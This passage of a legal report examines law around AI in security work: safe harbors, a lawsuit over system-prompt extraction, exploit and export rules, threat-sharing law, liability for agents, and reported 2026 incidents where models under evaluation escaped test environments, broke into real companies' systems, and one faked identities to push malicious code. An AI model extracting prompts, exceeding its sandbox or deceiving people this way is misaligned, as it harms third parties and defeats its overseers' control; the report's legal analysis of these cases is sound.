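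It is unclear which companies have adopted the template. HackerOne named none at launch. Its announcement mentions Anthropic and General Motors as customers, but a company can use the platform without adopting this safe harbor. Unlike the Gold Standard, the AI version is off until a company turns it on. Companies that do so display a badge on their program page, which is the simplest way for a researcher to check.

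### When a company sued over prompts

Companies have already sued over manipulative prompts, although the defendants were business rivals and not safety researchers. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, the maker of a medical chatbot for doctors, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in a federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accuses Louis Mullie, Pathway's chief medical officer, of registering with the identification number of a medical professional in Florida and trying to extract the chatbot's system prompt. One of his messages allegedly included "Haha pwned!!", gamers' slang for a humiliating defeat. In another, he allegedly asked about a drug's side effects, then told the chatbot to ignore that question and asked for its system prompt instead.

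OpenEvidence argued that this conduct was hacking under the CFAA, circumvention under section 1201 and a breach of its terms of use, among other claims. It said that investigating and blocking the accounts had cost well over $5,000, the usual threshold for a civil hacking claim. AI companies routinely investigate and block suspicious accounts, so if courts accept those costs as a loss, a company could reach the threshold against almost any persistent tester.

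Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that the dispute concerned only one 15-minute chat, in which the chatbot had revealed nothing. Pathway said Mullie had signed up under his real name and, as a Canadian doctor, had no American identification number to enter. Anyone could use the site without logging in, so Pathway relied on the *hiQ* ruling about public web pages. It also accused an OpenEvidence engineer of posing as a doctor to try Pathway's product.

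Pathway responded to the circumvention claim by citing the Register of Copyrights' 2024 view that jailbreak prompts do not bypass an access control. That was probably its best argument, but it was not certain to win, because the Register had been more tentative than Pathway suggested and the NTIA had regarded extracting a hidden system prompt as circumvention.

The court never resolved the question. Doximity, a larger company that OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence then dropped the case in October 2025 and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, that autumn.

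The Doximity case went further. Judge Richard Stearns allowed both companies' claims, including the hacking claim, to proceed in January 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*. The companies settled that October, as Hughes (2026) also reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

The decision to let OpenEvidence's claim against Doximity proceed means only that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, could be illegal. OpenEvidence accused Doximity's staff of posing as doctors as well as sending manipulative prompts, so the decision does not establish that prompts alone can be hacking. Researchers can avoid the legally riskier act, using a false identity, by registering truthfully.

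HackerOne's template would probably not have helped Pathway even if OpenEvidence had adopted it. Pathway described its prompts as "benign" and sent "in good faith", but it had not reported a flaw, and OpenEvidence would have argued that Pathway, a competitor, asked for its system prompt to copy the product.

### Why these promises do little for jobs A and B

The evaluator in job C has the most to gain from these safe harbors, because measuring how well a model can attack is research on the model. The 2024 proposal would clearly cover this work. HackerOne's definition fits it less well, since the developer may have meant the model to be good at writing exploits, and the people at risk are mostly not its users. The evaluator could argue that the developer did not intend the model to help criminals, and that the results show where its safeguards fail.

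The tester in job B is attacking a server, not studying the model. Permission for the attack has to come from whoever controls the server, so an AI company's promise about its own model doesn't help.

The promises offer little protection even against the AI company itself. If the model refuses to write an exploit and the tester rewords the request until it complies, this looks like a jailbreak to the company. The tester cannot honestly call it research on the model's safeguards, because the purpose was to get the exploit. Reporting the successful wording afterward would be useful to the company but would not change that purpose.

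The malware analyst in job A has the same difficulty. Finding out which servers a malicious file contacts is an ordinary use of the model, so a promise about flaws in the model does not cover it. Even a full technical safe harbor would protect the analyst's account only during research on the model. To use the model on malware every day without refusals or a ban, the analyst needs the AI company's permission for this kind of work. Vetted access is meant to provide that permission.

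## Laws on possessing and sharing exploit code and attack data

Protections against hacking charges are mostly irrelevant to the malware analyst in job A, who doesn't break into any systems. The analyst needs to know whether it is legal to possess or share the malware and any stolen data. Few laws ban such material outright. Most make its legality depend on what the holder intends to do with it, and several are stricter about sharing it than possessing it.

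### Offenses for making and holding attack tools

The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, opened for signature in 2001. Article 6 requires member countries to punish people who make, sell, obtain or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offenses, or a password that opens someone else's system. The article also covers possession. The drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise. Limiting the article to programs with no lawful use would have made cases nearly impossible to prove, and including every program an attacker could use would have outlawed ordinary security tools.

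Under the treaty, a person commits the offense only by acting "without right" and intending someone to use the item for a hacking crime. A separate paragraph rules out liability where the purpose is something else, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". The hired tester in job B and the analyst in job A both fit that wording. So does the evaluator in job C, because authorized testing is only an example. But the treaty requires governments to pass laws, and a defendant has to rely on the national law that implements it.

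Britain's version, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, has no separate exception for testing. It punishes anyone who makes, supplies or obtains a program or data intending it to be used for a hacking offense, with a maximum sentence of two years. An honest analyst has no such intention. People who publish exploits face greater legal risk, because it is also a crime to supply a program "believing that it is likely" to be used for an offense, and anyone who posts a working exploit for a common product knows that criminals will read it.

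The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool is widely available through legitimate channels and how many people use it lawfully. Those factors favor an established product such as Metasploit, a popular collection of exploits for testers. They help less with an exploit newly written by a model, because its only lawful user so far is the person who requested it. That person should keep the contract or test plan that explains the request. Campaigners for reform of the Computer Misuse Act have concentrated on its unauthorized access offense, not on section 3A.

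Germany caused more alarm in 2007, when it adopted section 202c of its Criminal Code. The section prohibits making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to illegally spy on or intercept data, if this is done to prepare such a crime. Several developers took security tools offline. The technology site TecChannel filed a criminal complaint against the government's information security office for helping the public obtain a password-cracking program, but prosecutors declined to pursue the complaint.

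The head of a security company, a university lecturer and a computer user then challenged the section before the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the court refused to hear their complaints because it concluded that the law didn't threaten them. Section 202c covers a program only if its author wrote or altered it for crime and that aim is outwardly visible, for instance in its design or marketing, so a program isn't covered just because attackers could use it. The security company also handled real malware, which the section does cover, but the company lacked the necessary intent because it used the malware in tests that its clients had approved.

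The decision protects most defenders, though other German courts treat it as guidance and are not formally bound by it. It offers less reassurance to someone who posts live malware for anyone to download, because German law often treats knowingly accepting that a crime is likely as a form of intent. Giving the same file to an AI company under a contract looks much more like giving it to a colleague.

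### Why American law mostly punishes use

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes what people do with a hacking program, such as entering a computer or damaging data, but not possession of the program itself. Its closest provision to a ban on hacking tools prohibits trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud. When the United States ratified the Budapest Convention in 2006, it reserved the right not to outlaw programs designed mainly to damage data or disrupt systems.

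American courts have held that source code can be expression under the First Amendment, so a law against writing or owning exploits would face a serious challenge. Prosecutors also have less need for such a law because they can charge a toolmaker as an accomplice. Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely, and sold it on a forum popular with hackers. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to aiding and abetting intrusions and received 33 months in prison. The case depended on his admission that he had meant to help buyers who wanted the program for hacking. A researcher who publishes an exploit so that people can test their own servers does not have that intent.

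The federal wiretap law is the main exception. It forbids people to make, possess or sell a device if they know, or have reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications, even if they don't plan to use it. In 2019, Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, pleaded guilty to two charges over banking malware he had written when he was younger. One of the charges was under this law. The judge sentenced him to time served. The law's wording could also cover an analyst who keeps a sample of spyware. The risk is low, because prosecutors have mostly used the law against people who make or sell such programs, and defendants dispute whether software alone is a "device".

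A few states have gone further. In 2021, Maryland made it a crime to possess ransomware with the intent to use it on someone's computer without permission, but exempted people with a genuine scientific, educational or testing reason. Michigan passed a similar law in 2018, and neither poses much legal risk to analysts.

Holding attack data can carry more legal risk than holding exploit code. Stolen files sometimes include sexual images of children, and American law has no research exception for possessing them. It allows a narrow defense for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them without letting anyone but law enforcement see them. An analyst who uploads a stolen archive to a hosted model before checking the files for such images could lose that defense.

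### Export controls on intrusion software

Export law can also cover exploit code, and a person sometimes needs a government license to send it abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. It added intrusion software to its control list in December 2013, after European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

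The entry defines intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections, and then either takes or changes data or makes a program run someone else's instructions. Most exploits and much malware fit this definition. The entry controls the systems that generate, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technical information ("technology") needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. A traveler with an infected laptop is therefore not exporting a controlled item.

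Researchers objected chiefly to the control on technology. A detailed report to a foreign software maker may contain the information needed to develop an exploit, such as how to get past the product's defenses. In 2015 HP withdrew from running a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. The US Commerce Department proposed strict rules that May, received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

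In December 2017 the member countries agreed to exempt two activities from the control on technology. The first, vulnerability disclosure, is reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them. The second, cyber incident response, is exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both exemptions depend on who receives the information, so a researcher can send exploit notes to the manufacturer without a license but might need one to send them to a friend who has no part in fixing the flaw.

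The United States adopted the controls in an October 2021 rule that took effect in March 2022. The rule includes an exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets people send controlled items to most of the world without a license. The exception doesn't cover embargoed countries or most government users in certain listed countries, including China. Private users in China can receive these items only in limited cases, such as vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Nobody may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will attack systems without the owner's permission.

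American export rules also don't apply to code and information that the author has made public. A researcher can post an attack framework publicly without a license but might need one to email it to a customer in Shanghai. This distinction makes little sense as a way to keep tools from attackers, but it spares open research from licensing.

### Whether a prompt can be an export

Sending controlled software or technology out of the United States is an export, even if the recipient is a computer. Letting a foreign national in the country see technology or source code is also an export, known as a "deemed export". Both rules could apply to a conversation with a hosted model.

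An American analyst who uploads an ordinary exploit or malware sample has probably exported nothing that needs a license, because intrusion software itself is not controlled. That may change if the upload includes the source code of a private attack framework or notes on building exploits that evade security products, in which case the user needs to know where the provider's servers are. An exclusion for end-to-end encrypted data is unlikely to help, because a hosted model has to process readable text. Even if everything stays in the United States, the upload could be a deemed export if a foreign engineer reviews flagged prompts, although the 2021 exception covers most such employees.

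The exemption for incident response is a poor fit because an AI company that answers questions about a break-in is not usually responsible for fixing anything, unless the victim has hired it to help. The broader 2021 exception is safer to rely on.

It is harder to say who exports an AI model's answer. If a tester in Brazil asks a model in Virginia for a method of developing exploits that evade detection, controlled technology that the tester didn't already have may leave the United States. Since 2009 the Commerce Department has taken the position that a company that only rents out computing power does not export what its customers produce with it. An AI company does more, because its model generates the answer. The company could argue that the customer caused the transfer, but a regulator would have good grounds to hold the company responsible. A user who receives the answer inside the United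 States becomes an exporter only by sending it on or carrying it abroad.

The model itself could in theory be a controlled item if its developer specially designed it to generate intrusion software. A general-purpose model that writes good exploits doesn't qualify. A company that trains a model solely for offensive work should get legal advice before delivering copies to foreign customers.

### What the Justice Department advised in 2020

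The Justice Department's cybersecurity unit published guidance in February 2020 for companies that watch criminal forums and buy back stolen data. It covers only federal criminal law and creates no rights, but it shows how the department's specialists view this work.

An analyst who reads a criminal forum and collects what members post runs little legal risk, even under an invented name. The analyst must enter the forum the ordinary way, without an exploit or stolen password, and must not impersonate a real person without permission. Asking questions is riskier, because investigators who later seize the forum's records may mistake the analyst for a criminal. The unit recommended written rules of engagement, good records and an established contact at the FBI. Helping other members is the riskiest. An analyst who supplies a working exploit to gain members' trust may be aiding a crime, whatever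 their reason for being there.

Someone who gives an AI agent a forum account should set these limits in the agent's instructions and tools, because an agent told to find out what a seller has may well start to bargain.

According to the guidance, prosecutors are unlikely to charge a company for buying back its own stolen records, since most of the relevant crimes require an intent to defraud or to commit another offense. If the purchase also contains other people's data, the buyer should set that data aside without examining it and contact the police or the owner. The unit also warned that sanctions and terrorism laws may forbid the payment, depending on who the seller is. Analysts who have a model summarize leaks collected in bulk are not following the advice about other people's data, although ignoring it is not itself a crime.

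### When Columbus sued a researcher

The guidance offered no protection from civil suits, and a case in Ohio showed why that matters. In July 2024 the Rhysida ransomware group attacked the city of Columbus, and in August it posted about three terabytes of stolen files on the dark web. Mayor Andrew Ginther told residents that the data was encrypted or corrupted and therefore useless to the thieves. A local security researcher who goes by Connor Goodwolf downloaded some of the files and showed reporters that they were readable. They included Social Security numbers and the names of domestic violence victims.

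On August 29 the city sued Goodwolf for invasion of privacy, negligence and conversion, the civil counterpart of theft. Without hearing from him, a court temporarily barred him from accessing, downloading or sharing the files. The city argued that he had exposed residents' data to a wider audience, because few people had the skill or the will to fetch it from a criminal site. City Attorney Zach Klein said the suit concerned the files, not Goodwolf's right to speak. In September the two sides agreed that he could discuss the breach but not pass on the data, and the city later dropped the case. The city eventually notified about 500,000 people that the attackers might have their information.

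No court decided whether the city's claims were sound. The conversion claim looks weak because copying a file that thieves have already published doesn't deprive the city of anything. The privacy claim was more serious because reporters saw people's records. Goodwolf could have shown them less, but he would have struggled to contradict the mayor without showing them any evidence. A defender who only needs to confirm that a leak is real should keep as small a sample as possible and not put it into a hosted model, because a plaintiff could call that a further disclosure.

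### The 2015 act on sharing threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives defenders one strong statutory protection for sharing attack data. It lets companies exchange certain information with each other and with the government, and bars lawsuits over those exchanges. The Act is separate from the cybersecurity agency CISA, which has the same initials.

The protection covers "cyber threat indicators". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) limits these to information "necessary to describe or identify" certain features of an attack, including a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, an attacker's control of a hijacked machine, and the harm an incident caused. Exploit code probably qualifies when the recipient needs it to understand the method. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), from the Department of Homeland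 Security and the Department of Justice, lists examples that include a researcher's technique for getting into an industrial control system and "unexecuted malware" that a manufacturer finds on its network. The departments doubted that the whole contents of a compromised hard drive would qualify, because most of the data is unrelated to the attack.

The act also protects the sharing of defensive measures, such as a firewall rule or a signature that detects a phishing campaign. A tool that gives its user unauthorized access to someone else's system doesn't count as a defensive measure, so this protection doesn't cover programs for hacking back.

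The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* sets the conditions for sharing threat indicators. The sharer must have a cybersecurity purpose, meaning to protect a system or its data from a threat or vulnerability. Before sharing an indicator, they must remove any information they know to be personal that is not directly related to the threat. They can check for it by hand or use software set up to remove it. Both sides must protect the indicator from unauthorized access, and the recipient must obey any lawful restriction the sharer places on its use.

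A company that meets these conditions may share "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice read this as overriding conflicting federal criminal and civil laws, including privacy laws, as well as state laws. On that reading, it should also override export controls, although the departments don't discuss them. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* also requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private party for sharing or receiving an indicator in line with the act. Early dismissal is a considerable advantage, because a researcher sued under the CFAA may have to spend months in litigation proving good intentions.

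The act would not have protected Goodwolf for showing residents' records to reporters. A description of stolen information can be an indicator, but describing the theft did not require the residents' names and Social Security numbers.

The protection has become unreliable because Congress keeps renewing it for only a few months at a time. The act first expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it that November through January 30, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, 2025), then let it lapse again for a few days. A funding law of February 3 restored it until September 30 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, 2026), and a stopgap bill then extended it to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).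 That was still the expiry date as of November 23 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026).

The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the information sharing law for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of threatening free speech. The Trump administration has asked for a simple extension. In November, 35 business groups wrote to the bill's negotiators asking for the ten-year renewal. They argued that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so defenders need to exchange information faster.

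If the act expires, it will still protect anything people shared while it was in force. Later sharing would not become illegal, but companies would again have to check it against privacy, antitrust and other laws. *Policy Pulse* argued in September that repeated short extensions already make company lawyers reluctant to approve sharing.

### Whether an AI provider can receive an indicator

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act doesn't specifically address artificial intelligence, but the act's general terms seem broad enough to cover an AI provider. The U.S. Code lets people share with any "non-Federal entity", which includes any private company except those that count as a foreign power, such as a business that a foreign government directs and controls. The recipient doesn't have to be a security firm or an American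 company.

Pasting malware into a chatbot can count as sharing intelligence, even if the analyst is buying a service, because the two departments treat every transmission of information to another organization as a separate act of sharing. They also count companies that run security for others among the permitted recipients. The purpose is clear enough when an analyst wants to find and remove the malware, but much less clear when an evaluator uploads a thousand old samples to test how well a model classifies them, since no particular system needs protecting.

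If the provider passes the sample to a subcontractor, that is a separate act of sharing, and the provider must meet the conditions itself. The departments' advice about industry information-sharing groups suggests that the analyst would keep protection even if a recipient later made a mistake. Using the sample to train a general chatbot would be hard to justify as a cybersecurity purpose. The analyst can forbid this use in advance, and the act would then require the provider to comply if the restriction is lawful.

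The act doesn't stop the provider from refusing the file or closing the account, because the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* leaves contracts and terms of service in force. It also preserves trade secrets and other intellectual property rights, presumably including any copyright in the malware.

The act may offer a second legal basis for uploading large volumes of logs. It lets a company monitor another organization's systems with that organization's written consent, and defines monitoring to include scanning or possessing the information on them. An employer that gave an AI provider this consent could argue that the provider was monitoring its network, and that the duty to remove personal information didn't apply because it covers only sharing. A court might still decide that the employer shared the logs by uploading them, so it is safer to remove personal information first.

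### What the analyst in job A should send

Suppose an analyst finds a password-stealing program that a phishing email brought onto the employer's network, and an archive of another company's customer records that the attacker left behind. The analyst may lawfully hold the program in the United States, Britain and Germany because the purpose is defense. The archive and some of the material around the program require more care.

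| Material | Position under the 2015 act | Safer handling |
|---|---|---|
| The original malware file | Usually an indicator | Send it after checking for embedded company data |
| A copy of the computer's memory while the malware ran | Partly an indicator, but may hold passwords and open documents | Extract the malicious code and send only that |
| The phishing email's sender, link and attachment | Usually indicators, even if they identify someone | Send them |
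| The names of the employees who received it | Usually not directly related to the threat | Replace them with job types, such as "senior managers" |
| The other company's customer records | Not needed to describe the theft | Describe the kinds of record, and tell the owner or the police |

The original file may contain confidential information. Attackers who target one company often write its server names or stolen passwords into the program. If the employer looks after systems for clients, a confidentiality agreement may forbid the analyst from sending this information to outsiders. The 2015 act probably would not excuse a breach, because it does not override contracts. Before an incident, the employer should agree with its clients to name the AI provider in their contracts as a permitted recipient.

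Personal data raises a similar problem where the act doesn't apply. A U.S. hospital that sends patients' records to an AI provider generally needs a special contract with that provider under federal health privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation recognizes network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data. The employer still needs a contract governing what the provider does with the data, and safeguards if the data leaves the EU, and a U.S. statute can't waive those EU requirements.

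Running an open-weight model on the employer's own computers avoids most of these questions because nothing goes to another company, but it doesn't give the employer any right to keep the stolen records. If an analyst prefers a hosted model, the expiry of the 2015 act would make little practical difference to sending it a malware sample without personal details, since hardly anyone would have grounds to sue. It would matter more if the sample had to include someone's personal details, such as the hijacked email account sending out the malware.

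## Responsibility for AI agents that reach other people's systems

People who run AI agents have less control than the analyst in job A, who chooses what to send to a model. An agent picks many of its own steps and may enter a computer that nobody meant it to access. American courts have barely begun to decide who is responsible when that happens. The first federal appeals case to consider an AI agent under the CFAA was a dispute about online shopping.

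### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the CFAA and California's equivalent statute.

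On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" of a violation and relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that 2016 decision, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook through its customers' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit suspended Chesney's order during the appeal.

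At oral argument, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report on Stockopedia. On August 4 the court rejected that analogy and vacated the injunction.

The court began with the text of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and the court considered the assistant a tool, however advanced, so it had to decide who had used it to reach Amazon. It chose the user, whose browser had sent every request. Perplexity's servers had guided the assistant but never contacted Amazon's. The EFF, which had filed a brief supporting this view, noted that Perplexity even used information about customers' Amazon accounts to instruct the assistant, and that the court still didn't consider this enough control to count as access.

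The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI-assisted browser.

Amazon's warning to Perplexity made no difference because the court never reached the question of authorization. In *Power Ventures*, the same court had assumed that the company itself was accessing Facebook and focused on whether Facebook had withdrawn permission. That decision therefore remains binding in the western states.

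The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," it wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service with users. Ropes & Gray think the result could be different for a more autonomous agent, or one that contacts a website from its developer's servers. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman read the opinion as inviting courts to look closely at how much a developer does for its users. In his reading, a developer that crossed an "undefined and currently invisible line" would itself become the responsible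 party.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that conflicted with what Perplexity's own servers showed (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The accusation could matter a good deal because the ruling depends on facts about how Comet works.

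Amazon is relying on contract law. That same weekend it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told customers in a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" violates the conditions of use they had accepted. Constantin reports that Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

### What the ruling means for a hired tester

In job B the tester is the user. A tester who sends an agent into a client's network is the person accessing that network, and is responsible even if the agent chose the exploit. *Policy Pulse* drew the same conclusion in August and added that the company that built the tool doesn't take over the tester's liability. Treating the agent as a tool also helps the tester, because it strengthens the argument that a client's general permission covers the agent.

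The ruling gives much less guidance about an agent that enters a system its user did not name. Comet's users had told the assistant to go to Amazon, so the court had no reason to decide whether a user "accesses" a computer that the agent picked. That question would arise if a tester named one client's network and later found that the agent had entered a cloud supplier's server. Even if the tester did "access" the server, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the access was intentional.

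Responsibility may also depend on where the agent runs. An agent on the tester's own laptop resembles Comet, because the laptop makes the connection. Many commercial agents connect to the target from the AI company's servers instead. If such an agent entered a supplier's server, the supplier could argue that the AI company had accessed it as well as the tester. That argument wouldn't release the tester, since nothing in the court's reasoning limits access to one person at a time, but it would give the supplier a second possible defendant and AI companies another reason to refuse this kind of work.

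Makers of automated testing products seem to face less legal risk when customers run the software on their own machines than when the maker runs a service that attacks targets from its machines.

Testers should still take objections seriously. If a supplier writes to a tester demanding that the agent stay away, *Power Ventures* applies directly to the tester, although it did not apply directly to Perplexity. A tester who then sent the agent back would be intentionally accessing the system, knowing that permission had been withdrawn.

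### The evaluation incidents of 2026

The evaluator in job C tries to avoid these questions by giving the agent only the evaluator's own machines to attack, but this approach failed repeatedly in 2026.

The best-known case involved OpenAI, which was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software. In July the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and staff connected it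 to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

That announcement led Anthropic to review its own records, covering 141,006 past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a model had entered the systems of real organizations, three in total. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious case, the model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a malicious program that the model had published ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

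Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day its review began. On July 27 it notified the affected organizations, except one that it could not immediately reach. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on July 30.

Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed its own incidents on August 4. During tests from July 25 to 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems in 10 of 122 runs, according to *Policy Pulse*. In the worst case, an agent invented identities and tried to persuade a volunteer who maintains an open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no harm. Staff contained the problem in about an hour.

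In June, an OpenAI agent also got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, Uren (2026) mentions a similar disclosure by Meta and a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May.

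Delays in telling victims ranged from a day after OpenAI connected the incident to Hugging Face to about three months in Australia. American law does little to shorten such delays. Most state data breach laws require the organization that holds the personal data to notify the people affected, but it cannot report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. An evaluator whose agent caused the breach often has no equivalent duty to tell the victim. *Policy Pulse* raised the same problem about the open-source maintainer, whom nobody was clearly responsible for warning.

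### Whether an unintended break-in is a crime

A person violates the CFAA's main provision only by accessing a computer "intentionally". Congress replaced "knowingly" with that word in 1986, and the Senate committee responsible explained that it wanted to punish deliberate intrusion but not mistaken or careless access. An evaluator who believed that the test was isolated from outside systems intended to attack only its own machines, which is lawful.

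The provisions on damage don't close this gap. The lesser offenses still require an intentional break-in, and the main one requires intent to cause unauthorized damage. The evaluator did intend an attack, as a prosecutor might point out, but on a target the evaluator owned and had every right to damage.

Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department lawyer who helped write the 2022 charging policy, reached the same conclusion, telling Johnson (2026) in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today." The policy also makes a charge harder to bring, because prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, harshly criticized OpenAI's publicity but pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that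 the crime is knowingly hacking a website.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argued for liability at a Senate hearing at the end of September. He said that if you took any long report on what happened at OpenAI and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", it would read like an indictment containing a confession. The comparison works because a company is usually criminally responsible for what its employees do on the job if they act at least partly for its benefit, and an employee's knowledge counts as the company's. Some of the agents wrote as if they knew what they were doing. One noted during the attack on Hugging Face that it was "arguably unauthorized", and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued an attack after concluding that the target was real.

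But Ohm's substitution assumes a point that a court would have to decide. In *Amazon*, the Ninth Circuit treated an agent as a tool, and a tool has no knowledge to attribute to its owner. That approach let the court avoid a question Judge John Hinderaker had asked at the hearing, whether an AI agent ever has intent. If other courts follow that approach, they may attribute the agent's actions to the evaluator but its apparent awareness to nobody, even though a human employee who wrote the same sentence would have exposed the company to prosecution.

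Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, offered Johnson a way around this. Kajunju argued that the first company whose agent escaped could say it didn't know this was possible, but after the second, third or fourth incident no company could say that, so another escape would be at least "knowing".

This argument is persuasive about the risk but weaker as a reading of the statute. Awareness that something might happen is normally recklessness, and the CFAA requires more for the access itself. Incident rates also vary enormously, from about one run in 23,500 in Anthropic's findings to about one in 12 in the British institute's. An evaluator who repeated a setup like the institute's for a hundred runs without changing it could be almost certain of another incident. Criminal courts have rarely treated such statistical certainty as intent to commit a particular act, but a jury might not see much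 difference.

An evaluator faces more legal risk after a warning, such as an outside company's address in the logs. A company can't protect itself by refusing to look, because courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge. Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, which puts it in a good position. OpenAI's record is more awkward because one of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, and the company restarted cyber evaluations after dealing with a related security incident in July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that incident didn't understand its wider significance. Some courts have combined what different employees knew to establish a company's knowledge, while others have refused, particularly where the crime requires intent. Even the combined knowledge of OpenAI's employees would have been about internet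 access, since none of them is known to have realized that agents were inside Hugging Face until July 20.

When two organizations run a test together, it may also be unclear which of them accessed the victim's computer. In *Amazon*, the user gave the instructions and the user's computer made the connection. In Anthropic's tests, Anthropic wrote the prompt, but the models worked in or through Irregular's environment. The Ninth Circuit didn't explain whether the instructions or the connection should decide the question when they come from different companies.

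The British institute's worst incident may not have been hacking. Anyone may propose a change to a public software project, so the agent's attempt to deceive the maintainer involved no forbidden access. Hacking law would have become relevant if the maintainer had accepted the code and it had run on other people's computers. For the other incidents, Britain's Computer Misuse Act would raise much the same difficulty as the American statute, because its basic offense requires the person to know that the access is unauthorized.

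### Whether the 2022 policy covers a careless setup

The research clause in the Justice Department's policy matters only if a prosecutor can show intentional access. Suppose an evaluator noticed the escape and took too long to stop it. To qualify as a good-faith researcher, the evaluator would have to show, among other things, that it carried out the work in a manner "designed to avoid any harm".

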